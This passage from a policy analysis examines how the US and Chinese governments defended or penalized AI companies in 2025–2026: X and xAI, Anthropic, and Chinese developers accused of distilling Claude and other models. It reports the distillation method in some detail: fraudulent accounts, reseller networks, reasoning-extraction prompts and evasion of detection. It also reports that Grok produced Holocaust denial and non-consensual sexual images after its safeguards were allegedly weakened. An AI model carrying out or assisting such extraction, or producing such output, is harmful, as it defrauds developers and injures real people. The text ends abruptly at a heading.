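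The United States then reduced its own enforcement. On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14209, which barred the Justice Department from opening new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribery abroad, for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. Its stated reason was that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness and therefore national security. This went further than Blair's argument, because Blair had at least tried to separate security from trade, while the order treated commercial advantage as a security interest in itself.

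The Justice Department ended the general pause with new guidelines on 9 June 2025. They required senior approval for new investigations and gave priority to bribery that was linked to drug cartels, threatened national security or deprived American companies of fair competition. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should not single out companies by nationality. But favouring cases in which American firms are the victims is hard to reconcile with Article 5's ban on considering the national economic interest.

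The law remained in force, and prosecutors resumed some corporate cases, including one in which the Guatemalan subsidiary of the telecommunications company Millicom agreed in November 2025 to pay about $118 million. Other countries had also begun to prepare for a smaller American role. In March 2025, weeks after Trump's order, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force. These prosecutors can pursue foreign companies with a sufficient connection to their countries, but the convention had long relied on American prosecutors to act when a home government would not.

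## The United States: defending X and xAI abroad, penalizing Anthropic at home

In 2026 the American government refused to help French prosecutors investigate X and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, and asked to join a lawsuit challenging an EU fine on X. The same year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a national security risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude.

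The EU fined X for breaking its rules on online platforms, not for exceeding any limit on AI. The French investigation applies French criminal law, and Anthropic's dispute began with a contract. None of these cases involved an arms-control-style treaty, and the European rules did not bind the United States.

### The EU's fine on X

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use through the social network X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act, a law that sets transparency and safety duties for large online platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million (about $137 million) after a two-year investigation. This was its first penalty under the Act, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

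The Commission found three breaches, according to its statement, which the security company Bitdefender quoted: the "deceptive design" of X's blue checkmark, a lack of transparency in X's database of advertisements, and X's failure to give researchers access to public data. Regulators thought the checkmark could expose people to scams because it looked like proof of identity but any user could buy it. None of the breaches concerned how xAI trained or released its models.

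The decision nevertheless covered xAI. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of an appeal by xAI's holding company, shows that the Commission treated Musk, X.AI Holdings, X Holdings and X Internet as a "single economic entity". Regulators do this so that a corporate group cannot escape a penalty by keeping its money outside the subsidiary that broke the rule.

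Musk and the companies filed three actions, which the EU's General Court in Luxembourg registered on 16 February 2026 (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). The court can annul a Commission decision in full or in part, but filing a case does not in itself suspend the decision.

Some of the objections are serious. X.AI Holdings says the Commission never properly notified it of the accusations, relied on evidence it had not disclosed, and fined the company for a period before it existed. The court could accept these points without finding anything wrong with the Act itself. ADF International, an advocacy group that supports X's case, also objects that the Commission acts as regulator, prosecutor and judge. The appeal is the main safeguard against this concentration of roles because it puts the decision before independent judges.

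### Washington's request to join X's lawsuit

On 24 September 2026 the United States asked to intervene in two of the three cases, the one brought by Musk and the one brought by X Internet and X Holdings. An intervener submits arguments in support of one side. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the court's statute allows a foreign state to intervene if it can establish "an interest in the result of the case".

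EU judges have let outside parties join cases before. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, was allowed to join cases that Apple had brought over another EU digital law. Microsoft joined a dispute about data transfers after arguing that the ruling could change its legal position (Newman, 2026, *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal*). The US government's interest is less direct than Microsoft's. The Justice Department argues that this is the first challenge to a Digital Services Act penalty to reach the court, and that the judgment could affect other American companies and relations with the EU.

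In late September, the United States' application to intervene and the appeals themselves were pending before the court. If the court admits the United States, the judges will hear its arguments but can reject them, and Washington will gain no power to cancel the fine or stop the Commission from opening new cases. If the court refuses, X can still make the same arguments through its own lawyers.

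Brett Shumate, head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, made a territorial argument, accusing the Commission of trying to regulate "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The argument is weak for X itself, which serves millions of Europeans and operates in Europe through an Irish company, X Internet. It is stronger for Musk's other businesses, which the department says have no connection to the services in question.

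The department also relies on the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders do not normally answer for what their company does. Most legal systems recognize this principle but allow exceptions. The US Congress created one by statute for export sanctions after the Toshiba affair, but X.AI Holdings argues that the Digital Services Act does not authorize one. The General Court therefore has a legal question to decide, and it would be wrong to dismiss the American position as a pretext.

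Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that legislating to protect citizens was a "sovereign right" and that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its decision in court. According to Cook and Chan, American officials have criticized the EU's digital rules as censorship. But the three breaches concerned misleading design and missing information, not a refusal to remove posts.

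Regnier did not expect the case to affect talks on softening the Trump administration's tariffs.

### The French criminal investigation

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in January 2025, after a French lawmaker reported that biased algorithms had probably distorted how the platform worked. In July it asked for access to X's recommendation engine and data on users' posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). Musk denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

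Grok's output then gave prosecutors more to investigate, Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*. In a widely shared French post, the chatbot said the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok corrected the claim in later posts. In early 2026, Grok also produced many sexualized images of real people without their consent, at the request of X users. The suspected offences now include complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of children.

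French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 together with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. In March they also sent the US authorities a more speculative theory that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned stock market listing.

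The Justice Department refused to help. In a letter of 17 April, which the Wall Street Journal obtained, the department called the French requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". It argued that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas" in a way contrary to the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. An xAI official thanked the department for rejecting an attempt to "compel our CEO and several employees to sit for interviews", Sultan reported for Reuters.

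A state seeking mutual legal assistance from the United States sends its request to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which can have US authorities collect records or question witnesses. Treaties commonly allow a state to refuse requests that concern political offences or would harm its essential interests. Because the receiving state decides whether these exceptions apply, it can usually refuse without openly breaking the treaty.

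The refusal closed the official route to records and witnesses in the United States, but French police could still search premises in France, question employees there and analyse what they had seized. Musk and Yaccarino stayed away on 20 April. Prosecutors had said in advance that their absence would be "not an obstacle" to the investigation.

On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers under French law. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the judges can summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation, or issue a warrant with the same legal effect if they do not appear. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime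 unit, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*).

A French warrant would make it risky for Musk to travel to France and perhaps elsewhere in Europe, but it would have little effect while he stayed in the United States. France could punish the companies more easily, since they have business and property there.

### How strong the free-speech objection is

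The American objection has some merit. The investigation began with the political slant of an algorithm, which American lawyers would tend to see as an editorial choice. American law also protects Holocaust denial. *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) describes the French unit as aggressive and distinguishes X, which enforces its rules imperfectly, from the messaging app Telegram, where large criminal marketplaces had flourished.

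But the unit has not singled out American companies. French authorities arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in 2024, and he faces preliminary charges. The unit is also investigating TikTok over content that allegedly promotes suicide.

The free-speech argument is weakest for the part of the case about sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect. If the US government had objected only to prosecuting opinions, it could have offered to help with that part of the investigation. Instead, the letter described France's requests in general as an attempt to regulate a platform's business activities through prosecution.

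In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX over these images on 23 November 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article, the states accuse the companies of deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. The companies allegedly instructed staff or systems to presume good faith and to treat the words "teenage" and "girl" as not necessarily meaning a minor. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

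The state lawsuits show that a company with the federal government's support against foreign prosecutors can still face cases at home. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and they can sue in American courts without the assistance that the Justice Department denied to France.

The department has also helped xAI inside the United States. In July 2026 it asked to intervene in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power the company's $20 billion data centre in Mississippi. The civil rights organization NAACP and other groups allege that xAI is violating the federal Clean Air Act by running dozens of turbines without the required permit. No foreign regulator was involved, so objections to European overreach cannot explain the department's support.

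### Why the Pentagon penalized Anthropic

Until early 2026, the US government treated Anthropic as a valued supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

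The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

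Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier could hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

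Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says this has lost it billions of dollars in business.

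The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Some of these concerns would trouble any military. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The technical fears had less support. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model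 once the Pentagon deployed it, and during the lawsuit the government backed away from its claim about backdoors.

The government also kept working with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying service, had begun to deploy it.

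### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement laws. It challenged one designation, Trump's order and the ban on contractors before Lin in San Francisco. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends such disputes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

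Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Congress had written the law at issue to guard against an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and she found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would do so. By the end of the case, the government's only stated reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company, partly because of its statements to the press. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

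The Washington court, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

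The courts applied different statutes, but they disagreed mainly about how far to trust the government's account of its own motives. Lin compared that account with what officials had said and done at the time. The Washington majority, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, gave more weight to the defence secretary's judgment of military risk. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had already questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

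The September ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling struck down the wider bans on its business with other agencies and contractors. Both disputes may continue. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. The government had appealed against Lin's temporary order in April.

Congress may narrow the power that Hegseth used. The *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, reports that a defence bill would bar the government from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

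Anthropic's supporters in court included former judges, former military leaders and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported the company and argued against retaliatory AI regulation in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026).

The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for keeping limits on its own product that the Pentagon wanted removed, not for breaking a safety rule. The episode therefore shows that Washington will penalize a leading AI developer heavily, but it is little evidence that Washington would do so to uphold an international limit.

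### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation is a better test of whether the government will hold AI companies to account. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

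The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could pursue a developer that misled customers about its safeguards, but it could not use this power to limit how capable a model may be. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information and does not mean it has broken the law. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

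The investigation began in the summer, a few months after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which raises the suspicion of retaliation. But it also covers OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI on the day that Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic, so revenge alone is a less plausible explanation. Safety incidents are also a legitimate subject for a consumer regulator.

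The FTC's later conduct should make its purpose clearer. The investigation will look like ordinary enforcement if the agency asks the same questions of xAI, whose chatbot caused one of the industry's worst public scandals, and bases any penalties on documented harm. But if it pursues Anthropic much harder than companies with similar records, retaliation will become the more likely explanation.

### Political standing and the identity of the accuser

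The different treatment of Musk's companies and Anthropic fits the idea that a government protects firms it regards as political allies. Uren describes the Trump administration as sharing Musk's outlook, while Hegseth promised to replace Anthropic with "a better and more patriotic service". Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them.

Personal loyalty alone does not explain the administration's defence of X and xAI. Musk and Trump fell out publicly in 2025 after Musk called the president's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", though by September 2026 they had reconciled enough for Musk to attend a White House state dinner. The Justice Department presented its intervention in Luxembourg as a defence of American digital companies in general, so it might have done the same for a company whose owner had no ties to the president.

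Europeans accused X and xAI, whereas Anthropic's main accuser was the US government. That government has reasons to resist foreign authorities whichever American company they pursue, although it has accused Chinese AI companies of misconduct. Because X and Anthropic differed both in their political standing and in who accused them, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

A foreign accusation against Anthropic would help show which of the two explanations is right. Washington might abandon the company, but its interest in Mythos suggests that it would not. Officials who distrust a developer can still want its models, and may be even less willing to let foreign inspectors examine them. A company could therefore keep the president's protection abroad after losing his favour at home.

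Selective treatment would also make compliance with an AI treaty harder to judge. A government could prosecute a developer it disliked, cite the case as proof of enforcement, and excuse a developer it favoured for the same breach. Other countries would therefore need to compare how the government treated each of its companies.

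## China and the accusations against its AI developers

China, like the United States, defended its AI companies against foreign accusations in 2026. From February, American developers and agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models by sending them huge numbers of disguised requests. Beijing denied the accusations, called the technique common practice and threatened countermeasures. It appears to have announced no inquiry of its own, and by mid-November it had apparently not retaliated over the issue.

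The dispute is about distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use, but no international rule forbids it and it is not clearly illegal in the United States. The episode is therefore evidence of how Beijing answers accusations, but not of how it would treat a treaty breach.

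### Anthropic's accusation and the evidence for it

Anthropic made the most detailed early accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February. It alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

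MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%. Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful, because DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria. A developer can train a model on the reasoning and use the grades to reward good answers.

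Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, payment patterns and the technical data attached to each request. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

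This is fairly strong evidence that people at the three companies used Claude heavily and against Anthropic's rules. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to their models, which would be hard to establish without the companies' own training records. Anthropic published a summary of its findings but not the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it cited the findings as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

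### The White House memo and the row over Kimi K3

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

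The argument became more heated after Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude to build it, using an internal platform designed to avoid detection. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose financial sanctions on companies that distilled covertly, or to place them on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American chips and software. Moonshot replied that K3's improvements came from its own work on the model's architecture, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures*.

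On 27 July, Beijing gave its first direct answer on K3 in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the American threats lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, and were a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry said China would take "all measures necessary" if the United States caused it substantial harm.

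In its only argument about the facts, the ministry suggested that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain their quality. But a developer can collect a rival's outputs while its own model is still in training, as MiniMax allegedly did. The rest of the statement avoided the question of whether Moonshot had used Claude. The claims that there is no proof of distillation and that distillation is normal anyway are consistent, but the second makes the denial less convincing.

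Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a fuller case that there is a double standard. In March the American coding tool Cursor launched a model without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers found out from an internal label. American academics had earlier trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. Anthropic itself had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

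These examples show that American developers also build on other people's work, sometimes without permission. The Cursor case is a poor match for the accusation against Moonshot, though, because Kimi K2.5 was open source and Cursor did not need false accounts to get it. The settlement over pirated books is a better reason to doubt that American companies hold themselves to the standard they demand of others.

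### What the Chinese government may have known

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of having extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies had allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies believed this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

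The commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) complained that the advisory had provided no evidence. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the allegations against individual companies, although the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted. Both criticisms are fair, because the advisory was specific enough for the companies to rebut, but outsiders could not check the intelligence behind it.

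The claim about the government's awareness is cautious, and knowing about distillation is different from ordering it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of distillation that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. But six competing companies could have adopted a cheap and effective method without any official telling them to.

The Chinese government has known of the accusations at least since Anthropic and the White House made them public. If a treaty had forbidden the alleged conduct, China's duty of due diligence would have required it to investigate from then on.

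### October's penalties and China's limited retaliation

On 19 October the United States took two measures against Chinese AI companies, neither of them a penalty for distillation. The Department of Homeland Security banned civilian federal agencies and their contractors from using DeepSeek's models or technology built with them. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the official notice, which warned that users' data could reach China. The department also feared that the models might contain malware.

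The same day, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's trade secrets. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The others were MiraclePlus, an incubator that had invested in it, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The judge had found too little evidence that Ding acted for the Chinese government's benefit, according to Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish news report. A Chinese company's gain does not by itself show that the state was involved.

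The commerce ministry condemned both measures and, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), still referred to the "so-called" theft of trade secrets. A jury had examined the evidence against Ding, so the ministry's denials evidently do not depend on how well an accusation has been tested. However, the jury was American, and it convicted Ding, not the five entities. The ministry also said that Chinese AI companies obeyed the law wherever they operated, and it urged Washington to use the new AI dialogue between the two countries.

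China had retaliated over a different matter earlier in the year. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. On 22 June China restricted exports to ten American companies and barred government bodies from buying the products of 46, according to Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026) and Tao and Qi's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) that these measures focused on rare-earth producers and on sectors such as defence, where the two countries already traded little. The firm thought China might want to avoid a serious escalation.

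Washington also held back in June, when it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). China's September threat to retaliate applied only if the United States penalized companies over distillation, which it had apparently not yet done. China's lack of retaliation therefore does not show that it was bluffing. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures again, this time over new American limits on access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

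### Whether China was shielding the companies

Some of Beijing's conduct looks like shielding. It rejected the accusations and gave no sign of having checked them. The commerce ministry did not mention an inquiry into the accused companies, or offer to show their records to a neutral expert, in any of its July, September and October statements.

But China also had a fair objection to the process. Anthropic competed with the companies it accused. The US government took up the complaint, gathered secret evidence and threatened penalties, while describing AI as a contest that America had to win. It could put a company on the Entity List without proving the accusation in court. No neutral body existed to hear the dispute, and Moonshot could hardly have cleared itself by opening its training records to American agencies.

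That objection justifies China's resistance to American penalties, but Beijing could still have opened its own inquiry, as it could have in Li Fangwei's case. Chinese officials may have questioned the companies privately. They may also have seen nothing to investigate, because the companies had not clearly broken any law. Beijing was probably both protecting its companies and making a reasonable complaint about their accuser, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

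If Washington accused a Chinese developer of breaching an AI treaty, Beijing's first public response would probably again be a denial, an accusation of double standards and a conditional threat. The distillation dispute is weak evidence of how China would respond to an international agency whose authority it had accepted. China's interests might also differ, because distilling American models helps Chinese companies catch up and does China little harm, whereas a training run that produced a dangerous model could threaten China itself. Beijing might then stop the developer quietly while denying everything in public.

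### Control over domestic AI companies

Beijing has far more power over its AI companies than these statements in their defence suggest. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules also govern what a chatbot may say. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write answers acceptable to censors to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid forbidden topics. If so, the alleged distillation was partly meant to satisfy the Chinese state.

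Many Chinese technology companies also have Communist Party committees, and the state can obtain their data. The American ban on DeepSeek relied partly on the broad legal authority of Chinese cyber and intelligence agencies to enter private companies' systems. The same authority would let Beijing inspect a developer's training records. By October the Chinese government had also proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited or restricted exports, according to a summary accompanying Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

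China has disciplined larger companies than DeepSeek. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized financial regulators in public. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance. The next year the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

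Beijing has cracked down on Alibaba, one of the six companies it defended in September 2026, so a company's importance to China does not protect it from its own government. However, Beijing's crackdowns served domestic aims such as financial stability, control of data and obedience to the Party. They show that Beijing can punish a leading company, as Washington did with Anthropic, but not that it would do so to uphold an international limit.

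New domestic rules may soon give Beijing another way to act. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These standards would presumably cover training as well as public release. If they overlapped with a treaty's limits, Beijing could punish an offender under its own law without seeming to give in to a foreign accuser. But these are only plans, and Chinese regulators often enforce existing AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities.

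Some proposals for an AI treaty would have independent national regulators license large training runs and shut down illegal ones. Critics doubt this would work in China, where regulators answer to the government and the Party. If the leadership valued a developer highly, officials might under-report a training run or accept a misleading safety test, and no independent agency could expose them. The securities regulator had approved Ant Group's stock market listing weeks before the authorities stopped it, which shows how dependent regulators can be.

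Local governments could protect a developer too, since they compete for investment and prestige. During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. A data centre that brought money and status to a province might receive similar help, even if Beijing wanted the centre to obey the rules.

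The reply to these critics is that central control also makes discipline easier. The cheating over pollution declined after Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. A company that the leadership decides to stop has little chance of delaying the decision in court the way Anthropic did in the United States. This is good reason to think China could enforce an AI limit quickly, but enforcement would depend almost entirely on what its leaders want. In the United States, by contrast, state attorneys general sued X and SpaceX while the federal government was defending Musk's companies abroad.

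China's civil nuclear industry shows that outsiders can do some checking even without an independent national regulator. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit Chinese facilities and work with government agencies. But China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and chooses which facilities to open to inspection, so these visits don't show whether it would admit inspectors to a site it wanted to hide.

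## When governments protect a company, and whether AI developers fit the pattern

A company's value to its home government does not by itself predict whether the government will protect it. China let Li Fangwei trade for years although he mattered little to its economy, while Japan penalized a Toshiba subsidiary and Norway shut down part of Kongsberg. The table compares the cases but leaves out Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the home government was the accuser.

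| Home government and company | Rule | Value to the state | State involvement | Outsiders' leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: A.Q. Khan and his laboratory | No treaty that bound Pakistan | Very high: nuclear deterrent, national pride | Disputed; his suppliers also served the state's own programme | American aid and arms sales, never made conditional | Pardon, house arrest, no foreign interviews |
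| Japan: Toshiba Machine and its parent | CoCom's export lists, a political promise | High for the parent | Company deceived the trade ministry | American market and military protection | A year of denial, then an export ban and a small fine; lobbying for the parent |
| Norway: Kongsberg | CoCom's export lists | State-owned arms maker, already failing | Company deceived the trade ministry | American market and military protection | Police investigation within months; lobbying against sanctions |
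| China: Li Fangwei | Political promise on missiles; UN sanctions on Iran | Very low | No public evidence of state direction | American sanctions and seizures, with little effect | Private promises, public protests, perhaps prison in about 2019 |
| Britain: BAE | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, legally binding | High: fighter exports, jobs, Saudi ties | Government was party to the sales | Peer review, American prosecution | End of the Saudi investigation; $400 million American fine |
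| United States: X and xAI | EU and French law | High: AI developer, military supplier | None known | European fines and criminal law | Refusal of legal assistance; request to join X's lawsuit |
| China: DeepSeek, Moonshot and others | No international rule; American companies' terms of use | High: leading AI developers | American agencies allege awareness | Chip controls, threatened sanctions | Denial, threats of retaliation, no announced inquiry |

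The need to protect secrets explains governments' firmest refusals better than prestige does. Pakistan's weapons programme had used Khan's suppliers, and the government never let foreign investigators question him. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had lied to their own governments, so those governments could blame the companies while exposing little more than their own carelessness.

Leverage mattered when outsiders were willing to use it. The United States had strong leverage over both Pakistan and Japan, but only Japan faced a serious threat of losses. Whether the rule was legally binding mattered less than one might expect. Britain dropped its investigation despite a treaty that listed unacceptable reasons for doing so, while Japan and Norway eventually enforced a non-binding gentlemen's agreement.

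Governments that protected a company often still accepted that the rule should apply in future. Pakistan, Japan and Britain passed stricter laws after their scandals, and Norway proposed one. Passing a new law is much easier for a government than giving up an offender, because it reveals no old secrets and singles out no company.

Seven cases that differ in so many ways cannot settle which factor mattered most.

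### A simple calculation

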